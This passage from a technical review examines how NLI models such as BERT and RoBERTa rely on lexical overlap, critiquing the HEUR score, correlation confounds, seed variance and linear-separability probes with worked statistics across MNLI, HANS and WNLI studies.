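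Hypothesis length may raise the correlation between overlap and confidence even if the model doesn't rely on overlap. A short hypothesis has fewer words that could be missing from the premise, and it also makes fewer claims for the model to check. Suppose that half the entailed pairs have short hypotheses, with a mean overlap of 0.95 and a mean confidence of 0.8, and the other half have long ones, with means of 0.75 and 0.6. Within each half, overlap and confidence are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation across all the pairs is then 0.32, entirely because of the difference between short and long hypotheses.

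Researchers can control for length by comparing pairs of similar length or by including length in a regression alongside overlap. The content that some WNLI hypotheses add is harder to control for, because the new words are themselves the reason to doubt the entailment. For example, "prehistoric" lowers the overlap score but also adds meaning that the reader has to evaluate. Researchers can't tell from the correlation whether a model is responding to that meaning or merely to a word that is missing from the premise.

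Adila and Kang propose repeating the measurements on random subsets, but this would not expose length as the cause in the example above. Each subset would contain about as many short hypotheses as long ones, so its correlation would again be about 0.32, apart from sampling error. They also suggest studying other heuristics, including those involving negation and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Coreference would be particularly relevant to WNLI.

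Their OOD sets are imperfectly separated from the training data. They cite research showing that models can assign high scores to some OOD examples because of estimation error, and they expect a cleaner separation to produce more accurate confidence scores. A cleaner separation might improve the maps, but it would not remove a confound such as length, because examples entirely unlike the training data can still include short hypotheses that are both easier and higher in overlap.

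### Sampling error

Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)* lists 635 training pairs for WNLI, one more than Wang and colleagues give, and 277 development pairs for RTE. A correlation from so few examples is imprecise. The usual way to get a confidence interval (here in the statistical sense, unrelated to the model's confidence) is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

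which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n examples. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to r gives a 95 percent interval. The table uses a correlation of 0.3 for illustration and assumes that half the pairs in WNLI and RTE are entailed.

| Examples | Number | 95% interval for r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched development set | 9,815 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| WNLI training set | 635 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
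| WNLI, entailed pairs | about 318 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| RTE development set | 277 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| RTE, entailed pairs | about 139 | 0.14 to 0.44 |

Given these figures, chance could explain a gap of 0.1 between the entailed curves for WNLI and MNLI, but not one of 0.4. Adila and Kang describe a "huge difference," so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it.

For WNLI, however, the intervals are too narrow. Fisher's formula assumes that both variables roughly follow a bell curve, but nine tenths of WNLI's overlap scores are exactly 1. If the first 100 rows are typical, only about 32 entailed pairs in the whole training set have incomplete overlap. The correlation depends mostly on the model's outputs for those 32 pairs.

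The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. In the first 100 rows, six premises appear twice, once with an entailed hypothesis and once with a non-entailed one. For example, "Bill passed the half-empty plate to John because he was full" appears with "Bill was full" and "John was full." If the rows are in random order and every training example had exactly one such partner, we would expect about eight repeats among 100 rows, so most examples probably have a partner.

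Within a single class, near-duplicates are the more common problem. Another example in Hugging Face's data has the same plate premise, except that it ends in "hungry" instead of "full," and the entailed hypothesis is "John was hungry." *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* notes that not all WNLI examples have a twin of this kind, and it isn't clear how many do. If twins reduced the 318 entailed pairs to the equivalent of 200 independent ones, the interval would widen to 0.17 to 0.42.

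Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they measure each patient several times. *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* (Bland and Altman, 1995) addresses such data, which researchers should not analyse as if every observation came from a different person. For WNLI, a simple precaution would be to group each premise with its near-duplicates, resample whole groups at random many times and see how much the correlation varies.

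### Three meanings of heavier reliance

Even a perfect measurement would leave open what it means for a model to lean more on overlap. It could mean any of the following:

- A larger cue weight: the same change in overlap moves the log-odds further.
- A larger effect on the answer: the same change in overlap moves the probability further, or changes the predicted label more often.
- A larger share of errors: overlap causes more of the model's mistakes.

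Because of saturation, a cue can have the same weight for two pairs but change the model's answer for only one. In the earlier example, overlap adds 2 to the log-odds for both pairs. When overlap rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the model's prediction for the unfamiliar pair changes from non-entailment to entailment, while its prediction for the familiar pair remains entailment.

Overlap can have a larger effect on the answer even when the cue weight is smaller. If overlap adds only 1 to the log-odds of the unfamiliar pair, its probability still rises from 0.14 to 0.31, twice the increase for the familiar pair. Conversely, if the cue weight doubles for the familiar pair, overlap raises its probability from 0.90 to 0.998, and the prediction stays the same.

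This argument assumes that the model is unsure about the unfamiliar examples. But a model can be confidently wrong about text unlike anything it trained on, and then overlap affects its probabilities as little as it does for an easy MNLI pair.

The share of a model's errors that fit the overlap heuristic depends heavily on which examples are in the test set. Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.07 percent, have complete overlap without being entailments. If a model gets 15 percent of a test set with the same make-up wrong, such pairs account for less than half a percent of its errors, even if it mislabels all of them. If the same model answers "entailment" to every pair in HANS, all of its errors there fit the heuristic, although its cue weight has not changed.

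On WNLI, the share of errors and the effect on the answer may support opposite conclusions about reliance. Overlap may well change the model's probabilities considerably there, but it can't be the reason the model rejects entailed pairs.

Adila and Kang argue that a model finds less it can use in OOD examples. That is a good reason to expect overlap to have a larger effect on the answer, because a fixed contribution from overlap will change the answer more often when the other evidence is weak. But the argument gives no reason to expect overlap to add more to the log-odds of an unfamiliar pair than to those of a familiar one. Testing that requires changing only the overlap and measuring how far the log-odds move.

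## How reliance on overlap changes during fine-tuning

Adila and Kang's rising curve for WNLI suggests that a model relies more on overlap the longer it trains. On HANS, reliance seems to fall with longer training. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that most of the models it tested labeled nearly every high-overlap pair as entailment after one epoch and did so much less often after six.

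### The HEUR score

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models of several sizes on MNLI. They tested them on the 10,000 HANS pairs that target lexical overlap, half of which support the heuristic and half of which contradict it. Their HEUR score is

HEUR = accuracy on supporting pairs − accuracy on contradicting pairs.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 100, and a model that labels every pair correctly scores 0. The researchers trained each model six times, varying the seed and the learning rate, and reported medians. The table gives percentages after the first and sixth epochs. The last column is the mean of the supporting and contradicting accuracies.

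| Model | MNLI | Supporting | Contradicting | HEUR | Mean on HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-mini | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | 49.5 → 49.5 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
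| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 4.2 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

HEUR falls steeply in every row, while MNLI accuracy rises by at most 1.5 points for every model except the smallest. MNLI accuracy alone would have given little reason to train beyond the first epoch. The paper's abstract states that longer training leads models to "abandon" the heuristic, but the conclusion claims only that longer fine-tuning "may reduce" reliance on it.

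### Fewer entailment answers or better ones

HEUR cannot tell whether a model has learned anything about which pairs are entailments. Let S be the accuracy on supporting pairs and C the accuracy on contradicting pairs, in percent. The model answers "entailment" on S percent of the supporting pairs and on 100 − C percent of the contradicting ones. Since the two groups are the same size, its overall share of entailment answers is

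[S + (100 − C)] / 2 = 50 + HEUR / 2.

HEUR therefore measures only how often the model answers "entailment." A model that answers at random has a HEUR of about 0, as a perfect model does, but its mean accuracy is 50 percent rather than 100.

BERT-base went from answering "entailment" on 97 percent of the pairs to 59 percent. But after six epochs it gave this answer to 62.0 percent of the supporting pairs and 56.5 percent of the contradicting ones, so it could hardly distinguish them. Signal detection theory offers a measure of this ability that does not depend on how readily the model answers "entailment":

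d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of supporting pairs called entailment) − Φ⁻¹(share of contradicting pairs called entailment),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If the model's scores for each kind of pair follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. For BERT-base, d′ is 0.13 after the first epoch and 0.14 after the sixth. The model gained 40 points on contradicting pairs and lost 35 on supporting ones, which is what one would expect if only its threshold for answering "entailment" had moved.

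For RoBERTa-base, d′ rose from 1.2 to 2.8. The model learned to reject three quarters of the contradicting pairs and still accepted 98 percent of the supporting ones. This is a real improvement that "abandon" describes fairly. BERT-large lies in between, because it improved by 40 points on contradicting pairs but got about 9 points worse on supporting ones.

BERT-mini resembles BERT-base, though its figures are less certain. The paper's listed changes in HEUR for BERT-mini and the next larger model, BERT-medium, match the other columns only if the two models' rows are swapped at one of the two stages. Whichever order is right, the mean accuracy of both models stays between 49 and 52.3 percent.

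BERT-base's shift might still reflect a change in how it treats overlap. If the cue weight falls, every HANS pair loses some of its evidence for entailment, and a model with no better evidence will answer "non-entailment" more often. A model that became less likely to answer "entailment" only on unfamiliar sentences would produce the same figures. HANS can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no low-overlap pairs. The model did not become less likely to answer "entailment" everywhere, or its MNLI accuracy would probably have fallen.

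The trend is also weaker on other tasks. Bandel and colleagues trained models to judge whether a passage answers a question and tested them on 365 questions that share most of their content words with the passage. For ELECTRA-large, another relative of BERT, HEUR was 18.1 after one epoch and 18.8 after six. The researchers note that HEUR had been higher midway through the first epoch, so the model may have started relying less on the heuristic before their first regular measurement.

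### The first thousand examples

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) examined how a model acquires the overlap heuristic in the first place. They turned each NLI pair into a fill-in-the-blank text, with the premise as a question, then a blank, then the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large had to fill the blank with "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) or "no" (contradiction). Since pre-training had already taught the model to fill blanks, they could test it without any NLI training and then fine-tune it on 16 to 512 examples per label.

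Without fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1 percent on MNLI and 62.6 percent on HANS. With 512 examples per label, it scored 84.3 percent on MNLI but 54.8 percent on HANS. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, median accuracy reached 100 percent on pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer and fell below 10 percent on pairs where it gives the wrong one. The fall in overall HANS accuracy doesn't show that the model lost some of its ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, measured by d′, because a strong shift towards answering "entailment" pulls accuracy on a balanced test set towards 50 percent even if d′ stays the same.

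The result also held without the fill-in-the-blank format. A RoBERTa-large model with an ordinary classifier head, trained on the same amount of data, scored 52.6 percent on HANS. Utama and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, found much the same pattern, and concluded that the heuristic comes from the amount of data, not the number of training steps.

Based on the counts for the full training set, a sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs would contain about eight complete-overlap pairs that are entailed and one that is not. Repeating such a sample for more epochs gives the model no new evidence against the heuristic. Penalizing large changes from the pretrained parameters helped more, raising HANS accuracy from 54.8 to 60.2 percent while lowering MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. The pretrained model evidently already had some of what it needed for HANS, and fine-tuning on a small sample overrode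 it.

Adila and Kang's results, together with Bandel and colleagues' figures, suggest that reliance on the heuristic first rises and then falls. After training on 1,536 examples, RoBERTa-large classifies fewer than 10 percent of the contradicting pairs correctly. It classifies 81.4 percent correctly after one epoch on MNLI and 92.4 percent after six. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently. If it holds, reliance rises almost entirely within the first epoch, before Adila and Kang's first measurement on MNLI.

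### Learning from rare contradicting examples

The later fall seems to come from the few MNLI training pairs that contradict the heuristic. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found only 261, perhaps because the two groups split the text into words differently, but even 727 is less than 0.2 percent of the training data.

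When BERT-base was fine-tuned for 20 epochs, accuracy on the MNLI development set levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with an overlap of at least 0.8 took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average training loss.

The loss function would lead one to expect this. Early in training, a rule such as "high overlap means entailment" reduces the loss on many pairs at once. Once the model has fitted those pairs, they contribute little to the loss, and the exceptions account for a growing share of what remains. A model could reduce the remaining loss by memorizing each exception, but that would not help on HANS, whose sentences it has never seen.

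To test whether the exceptions cause the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed training pairs with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4 percent of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs had no such effect.

The experiment shows that high-overlap, non-entailed pairs matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 727 with complete overlap. The removed 6.4 percent is about 25,000 pairs, so most of them had incomplete overlap. Removing them also makes overlap a better predictor of entailment in the remaining data. The models may therefore have done badly both because they weren't trained on these exceptions and because the shortcut became more accurate on the training data.

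Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, approached the same question by adding training instead of removing data. An example is *forgettable* if a model labels it correctly at some point and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. They collected the 63,390 MNLI examples, about a sixth of the dataset, that were forgettable for a simple model that averages the word vectors in each sentence and ignores word order.

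Across MNLI, entailed pairs have more overlap than non-entailed ones (0.33 against 0.22, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences). Among the forgettable examples, entailed pairs have less overlap than the rest (0.26 against 0.30). The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on only the forgettable examples for three more. The second stage raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9 to 70.5 percent and lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.4 to 83.1 percent. When they instead used the same number of random examples in the second stage, HANS accuracy reached only 63.6 percent.

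That last comparison separates the effect of extra training from the effect of the choice of examples. Three more epochs on ordinary MNLI pairs barely improved results on HANS, at least at the lower learning rate of the second stage. But forgettable examples differ from the rest in more than overlap. In MNLI, 31.5 percent of contradictions have a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 9.9 percent of the forgettable ones. The gain on HANS may therefore come partly from weakening several shortcuts at once.

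Larger models seem to learn more from rare examples, and Bandel and colleagues suspect that this ability comes from pre-training. They used an ensemble of language models to sort 3,000 sentences by probability, then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the words better. The large versions' perplexity was 4 to 8 percent lower than the base versions' on the probable sentences and 15 to 33 percent lower on the improbable ones. This fits their explanation, but predicting unusual sentences is a different task from learning an exception to a rule about labels.

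### Differences between training runs

These trends describe averages or medians over several runs, and individual runs can differ widely. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for three epochs, varying only the initial weights of the classifier head and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the MNLI development set was between 83.6 and 84.8 percent in every run, but accuracy on the contradicting overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5 to 55 percent, with a mean of 28.

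A shift in the decision threshold can't explain this range, because accuracy on the supporting pairs stayed between 93 and 98 percent. The best run on contradicting pairs therefore averaged at least 74 percent over both groups, and the worst averaged at most 51.5 percent. Some runs learned to distinguish the two groups to a useful extent, while others barely did. Accuracy also varied by construction. For pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0 to 66 percent, but no run exceeded 4 percent on passives.

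These runs also make BERT-base's shift in Bandel and colleagues' experiment look less typical. After three epochs, the 100 models averaged 96 percent on supporting pairs and 28 percent on contradicting ones, a mean of 62. Bandel and colleagues' BERT-base had a mean of 52.8 after six epochs. Differences in software may explain part of the gap. *Generalization in NLI* reports that BERT-base averaged 54 percent on HANS with a widely used training program and 69 percent with the researchers' own, although the two versions were almost equally accurate on MNLI. Whether BERT-base improves with longer training may therefore depend on the implementation.

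In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) investigated why results on diagnostic sets vary so much by training several models with ten seeds each. After adjusting for dataset size, the standard deviation of accuracy on HANS was about 11 times that on MNLI for BERT-base and 15 times for RoBERTa-base. Accuracy on HANS also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next within a run, while the MNLI curve was smooth.

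They traced most of the variation to predictions that change together. If a test set has n examples, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the correlation between any two outcomes across runs is ρ, the variance of accuracy is

p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If a model has a 0.5 probability (p) of getting each of the 1,000 pairs from one HANS template right, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of its accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. If the outcomes have a correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 16 points. A model that learns what a passive means will get many pairs from a passive template right at once, so adding more pairs from that template does little to reduce the variation in accuracy. WNLI, which was not among the datasets in this study, also contains many near-duplicates, and Adila and Kang's curve for it comes from a single seed.

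Juneja and colleagues asked whether the good and bad runs are extremes of one population or belong to separate groups. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 BERTs and mixed the parameters of two at a time:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

If the loss on MNLI stays low for every mixture of two models, the models lie in the same low-loss region, or *basin*. If the loss rises for some mixtures, a barrier separates them. The researchers used the size of these barriers, without using HANS, to sort the models into one group of 88 and another of 12. Average accuracy on contradicting overlap pairs was 30.1 percent in the larger group and 9.6 percent in the smaller. On MNLI, the groups differed by only half a point.

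*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) overstates the match when it describes splitting the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to splitting them by basin. No model in the smaller group scored above about 16 percent, but the larger group has a standard deviation of 11 points, so it probably includes several models that did just as badly. On average, models in the larger group also got most of the contradicting pairs wrong.

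Longer training might not help a model that starts in the worse group. Juneja and colleagues followed models through fine-tuning and found that those near the boundary between groups could drift towards the better one, while those near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it. They trained for only three epochs on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of duplicate questions, so it is uncertain whether a BERT model in the worse group would stay there after six or ten epochs on MNLI. They also found no clear groups among RoBERTa models, the kind Adila and Kang trained, so the problem may not affect those models.

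### Falling HEUR and rising correlation

Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa models became less likely to label high-overlap HANS pairs as entailment over roughly the same part of training in which Adila and Kang's correlation rose. Both results can be right because they concern different quantities.

HEUR depends only on how often the model answers "entailment", while the correlation depends on how closely the model's confidence follows differences in overlap. The correlation can't be computed on HANS, where every pair has an overlap score of 1. The two studies' results are broadly consistent on how often the model answers "entailment". Adila and Kang's model kept rejecting the supporting WNLI pairs, so a HEUR score for WNLI would probably have been low, or even negative.

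A change in level can also raise the correlation by itself. Suppose the log-odds of entailment are 3.5 for pairs with complete overlap and 2.5 for pairs with an overlap of 0.8. The probabilities are 0.97 and 0.92, a difference of 0.05. If training then lowers both log-odds by 3, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, a difference of 0.24. HEUR would fall on pairs like these because the model answers "entailment" less readily, but the model's probabilities now vary much more with overlap, even though the cue weight has not changed. On WNLI, the probabilities for the supporting pairs seem to have started low instead of high, but a move from near 0 towards the middle would magnify the difference in the same way.

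Averaging over epochs, which affects confidence but not HEUR, could even hide a decline in reliance on overlap. Suppose the slope β of each epoch's probabilities on overlap falls steadily from 1 to 0.6 over eight epochs. Overlap has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is independent across epochs. The correlation between overlap and *confidence* still rises from 0.24 to 0.49, because averaging removes noise faster than the slope declines. If half of the remainder's variance is instead the same in every epoch, the correlation rises only to 0.26. So averaging could turn a real decline into a modest rise, but a large rise would require the remainder to be mostly noise that varies between epochs.

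The third difference is what the test sentences require. Tu and colleagues found that HANS sentences are so regular that models trained directly on them quickly reach 100 percent accuracy. The exceptions in MNLI can teach a model enough about word order and clauses to help with such sentences, but they are unlikely to teach it which noun a pronoun refers to, which is what WNLI tests. A model could therefore stop using the heuristic on HANS and still have little except overlap to rely on in WNLI.

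An experiment in *Generalization in NLI* gives this idea some support. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base for four epochs, selected the training pairs in the hard region and inserted random characters into 30 percent of the content words. Accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions. With RoBERTa-base, it rose by 12 points and fell by 8. The researchers suggest that the inserted characters hid the subtler evidence for non-entailment, which models learn late, so the models relied on the remaining overlap. Almost any disturbance might have improved some answers, because the model had done badly on these pairs, but that wouldn't explain the losses on contradictions.

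Still, the model in that experiment moved towards predicting entailment, whereas the one on WNLI tended to reject entailments, so unfamiliar or damaged text does not always push a model towards the overlap heuristic.

HEUR scores for HANS alone can't show whether reliance on overlap grows more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, since they have no in-distribution counterpart. Tu and colleagues come closest to providing one by also tracking BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailed MNLI development pairs with high overlap. It levelled off around the tenth epoch, at about the same time as accuracy on HANS. If reliance on overlap had been growing only on unfamiliar text, accuracy on HANS should have stalled or fallen while accuracy on the MNLI pairs kept rising.

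## Whether the encoder or the classifier head fails on unfamiliar examples

When a model labels a non-entailed HANS pair "entailment," the encoder may have given the pair a vector much like those of entailed pairs, or it may have given the pair a distinguishable vector that the classifier head then mislabeled. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that the head is often at fault, and that poor results on HANS therefore don't show that a model lacks the necessary linguistic knowledge.

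The division also matters for the claim that models rely more on overlap when the data is unfamiliar. In a two-label model whose head is a single layer, the log-odds of entailment are

log-odds = w · h + b,

where h is the encoder's vector, w contains one weight for each of its 768 entries, and b is a constant. If a change in overlap alone moves the vector by Δ, the log-odds change by w · Δ, which is the cue weight. The head applies the same w to every pair, so the cue weight can be larger on unfamiliar text only if the encoder moves the vector further, or more nearly in the direction of w. A badly placed b biases the answers towards one label but doesn't change any cue weight.

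### A new classifier for each test set

Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) on MNLI for five epochs. They then froze each encoder, computed its vectors for a test set and fitted a new linear classifier to those vectors using the test set's own labels. They call this classifier's accuracy *linear separability*. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. The table gives their results for BERT, in percent.

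| Test set | Original head | New classifier | New classifier, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (mismatched) | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| MNLI, "and true is true" added to hypotheses | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 |
| MNLI, "and false is not true" added to hypotheses | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |

On HANS, BERT's original head labels 97.7 percent of the entailed pairs correctly but only 32.4 percent of the non-entailed ones. The new classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly. When Delbari and Pilehvar plotted the vectors in three dimensions, the MNLI pairs formed three "petals," one per label. Most HANS pairs lay in the entailment petal, but entailed and non-entailed pairs occupied different parts of it.

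The separability figures are probably not accuracies on held-out pairs, although the paper mentions held-out data. The control uses shuffled labels, which carry no information, so a classifier should score 50 percent on new HANS pairs. It does slightly better on the 30,000 pairs that the researchers used to fit it, because 768 weights can match some of the random labels by chance. With p = 768/30,000, a least-squares fit should score about Φ(√(p/(1 − p))), or 56.4 percent, on those pairs, which is close to the reported 56.2. Scoring the classifier on the pairs used to fit it makes little difference for HANS, since fitting random labels gains only about 6 points.

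The researchers also compared two BERT models with different random seeds. One scored 67.6 percent on HANS and the other 52.8, but their separabilities were 95.5 and 95.0. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder learns much the same thing in every run, and that the head's random starting weights cause the large differences between seeds.

Two runs are too few to establish this, and scores of 95 leave little room to show a difference. It is also hard to attribute the result to the starting weights alone. With a frozen encoder and a single-layer head, the loss is convex, so training leads to nearly the same predictions from any starting point. The starting weights matter because the encoder and head change together during fine-tuning. The two encoders may well differ in how their HANS vectors lie relative to w, which separability does not measure.

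### Thirty templates

High separability does not necessarily mean that the encoder represents entailment. Each of the 30 HANS templates has 1,000 pairs, all with the same label, so a classifier that can recognize the template can predict the label. For example, it could learn to label pairs like "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept" as non-entailments without representing anything about what "if" means.

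A linear classifier has enough capacity to do this. If the vectors from each template form a tight cluster, a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can generally separate any 15 of the clusters from the other 15, even if the 15 are chosen at random. The shuffled-label control doesn't rule this out, because it gives different labels to pairs from the same template. A better control would assign each template one random label, shared by all its pairs. A stricter test would fit the classifier on some templates and score it on others.

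The three-dimensional plots are better evidence for Delbari and Pilehvar's interpretation. A flat boundary in three dimensions can produce at most 8,180 of the more than one billion ways to assign two labels to 30 points, so if the true labels separate cleanly there, arbitrary template clusters are an unlikely explanation. But they report separability only for the full vectors, and the plots show only that the classes are visibly apart.

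They also found that separability on HANS rose as they fine-tuned BERT on more of MNLI, from 5 to 100 percent of the training set. Learning the task evidently makes the HANS classes easier to separate, but it might also make the templates easier to tell apart, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

Delbari and Pilehvar point out that separability is not always high. They fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases in Quora Question Pairs and tested it on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. BERT classified most of the pairs as paraphrases, although nearly half were not. A new linear classifier scored only 61.4 percent, against 57.2 percent with shuffled labels. The researchers take this as a sign that separability reflects something the NLI models have learned.

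However, the template explanation predicts the same contrast. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that HANS comes from a designed grammar, while PAWS relied on human annotators. The numerical reasoning set, which has the highest separability in the table, also has automatically generated hypotheses.

The altered MNLI pairs avoid this problem. The phrase "and true is true" is the same in every hypothesis, so it can't reveal the label, and people wrote the underlying pairs about many subjects. Adding the phrase lowers the original head's accuracy from 84.4 to 59.0 percent, but a new classifier scores 80.9, almost as high as on unaltered pairs. The encoder therefore preserves most of the information about entailment, and the original head fails to use it. This supports Delbari and Pilehvar's argument better than HANS does, though only for a crude change that requires no new knowledge of grammar.

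### Moving the threshold

Fitting a new classifier changes all 768 weights. A much smaller change is to keep w and adjust only b, which is equivalent to moving the probability threshold above which the model answers "entailment." Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tried different thresholds on HANS and found that BERT-base could distinguish entailments from non-entailments, but only with a very high threshold, because it was overconfident in entailment. After they fine-tuned it further on forgettable examples, the best threshold was 0.5.

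The template objection is much weaker here, because w comes from MNLI and a single threshold cannot memorize 30 templates. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them in the text, though they can be estimated from Delbari and Pilehvar's figures. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed for d′, the best threshold gives an accuracy of Φ(d′/2).

| Model | HANS accuracy, original head | Estimate with best threshold | New linear classifier |
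|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 53.5 | 62 | 91.1 |
| BERT | 65.0 | 78 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 87 | 95.4 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, a better threshold would remove more than a third of the errors. These errors occur because the models' scores differ between the two groups in the right direction but are too high overall. DistilBERT's scores barely distinguish the two groups, so no threshold would help much, yet a new classifier trained on its vectors does almost as well as with the larger models. Either DistilBERT's head uses almost none of the relevant information in its vectors, or much of the 91.1 percent comes from recognizing templates.

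### Removing the link between overlap and the label

If the only problem is that overlap predicts entailment in MNLI, removing that association should fix it. Delbari and Pilehvar sorted the training pairs into 100 bins by overlap percentage and kept equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs in each bin. This left 235,000 pairs in which overlap no longer predicts the label.

| BERT trained on | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, total |
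|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 84.7 | 97.7 | 32.4 | 65.0 |
| Overlap-balanced MNLI | 81.6 | 79.1 | 48.8 | 63.9 |

Accuracy rose on the non-entailed half but fell by slightly more on the entailed half. Delbari and Pilehvar reason that if the overlap heuristic were the primary cause of the bias, balancing should have improved overall accuracy.

Total accuracy on HANS is a poor test of whether a model follows the heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer on every entailed pair, so a model that stops following it will lose accuracy on those pairs unless it has learned something better. The HEUR score, which is the gap in accuracy between the entailed and non-entailed pairs, fell from 65.3 to 30.3 after balancing. This suggests that the association in MNLI causes a good part of the tendency to follow the heuristic.

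But the model also became worse at telling the two groups apart. Its d′ fell from about 1.5 to 0.8, and even the best threshold would give only about 65 percent accuracy, compared with 78 percent for the model trained on all of MNLI. The smaller training set may be partly responsible, since balancing removed 40 percent of the pairs.

Balancing also can't add the non-entailed pairs with high overlap that a model needs to learn from to do well on HANS. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted as contradicting the overlap heuristic, at most 130 have the rarer of the two non-entailed labels. If Delbari and Pilehvar measured overlap in the same way, the balanced set contains at most 390 pairs with complete overlap and leaves out more than 2,000 entailed ones.

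Delbari and Pilehvar have a stronger case about the errors that remain. The balanced model still labelled 51 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs "entailment," although only a third of its training pairs at each level of overlap had that label. The simple association between overlap and entailment cannot explain this. The model may respond to a more general similarity between the sentences, or it may never have learned enough about constructions such as passives. Overlap seems to be an important cause of the bias towards entailment, but balancing the training data doesn't give the model the knowledge it needs to answer correctly.

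### Retraining only the head on MNLI

Delbari and Pilehvar needed labels from HANS to find a boundary that works on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tried to correct the head using MNLI alone. For each of several cues, including high overlap and negation in the hypothesis, they selected equal numbers of pairs with and without the cue under every label. They then froze the encoder and retrained the head on these pairs.

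BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.4 points, and its robustness did not improve. Its accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, already the model's lowest, fell from 62.1 to 37.9 percent. A version with a different penalty on the weights averaged 51.3 percent on HANS, compared with 52.4 for the original model. RoBERTa's results hardly changed.

To measure the effect of a cue, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite pairs to remove the cue but keep the label, then measured how much BERT's probabilities changed. Retraining the head reduced the average change by 62.3 percent, about as much as fine-tuning the whole model on the same pairs. The reduction may partly reflect less decisive predictions overall, so it doesn't show that the weight on the cues fell by the same amount. As with overlap-balanced training, weakening a cue did not by itself make the model better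 at the task.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen head is too inexpressive to correct shortcuts spread across three labels. Delbari and Pilehvar's results count against this explanation for HANS alone, since a linear classifier can label the HANS vectors almost perfectly. It seems more likely that many boundaries work on MNLI, and the balanced MNLI pairs don't determine which of them also work on HANS. A single linear head might also be unable to handle both datasets at once, but neither study tested this.

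However, the two studies trained their encoders for very different numbers of updates. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT received about 1,900 updates over five epochs, with 1,024 examples per update, while Delbari and Pilehvar's received about 61,000. Delbari and Pilehvar found that separability on HANS rises during training, so Ravuru and Srivastava's frozen BERT may have contained less information that a new head could use.

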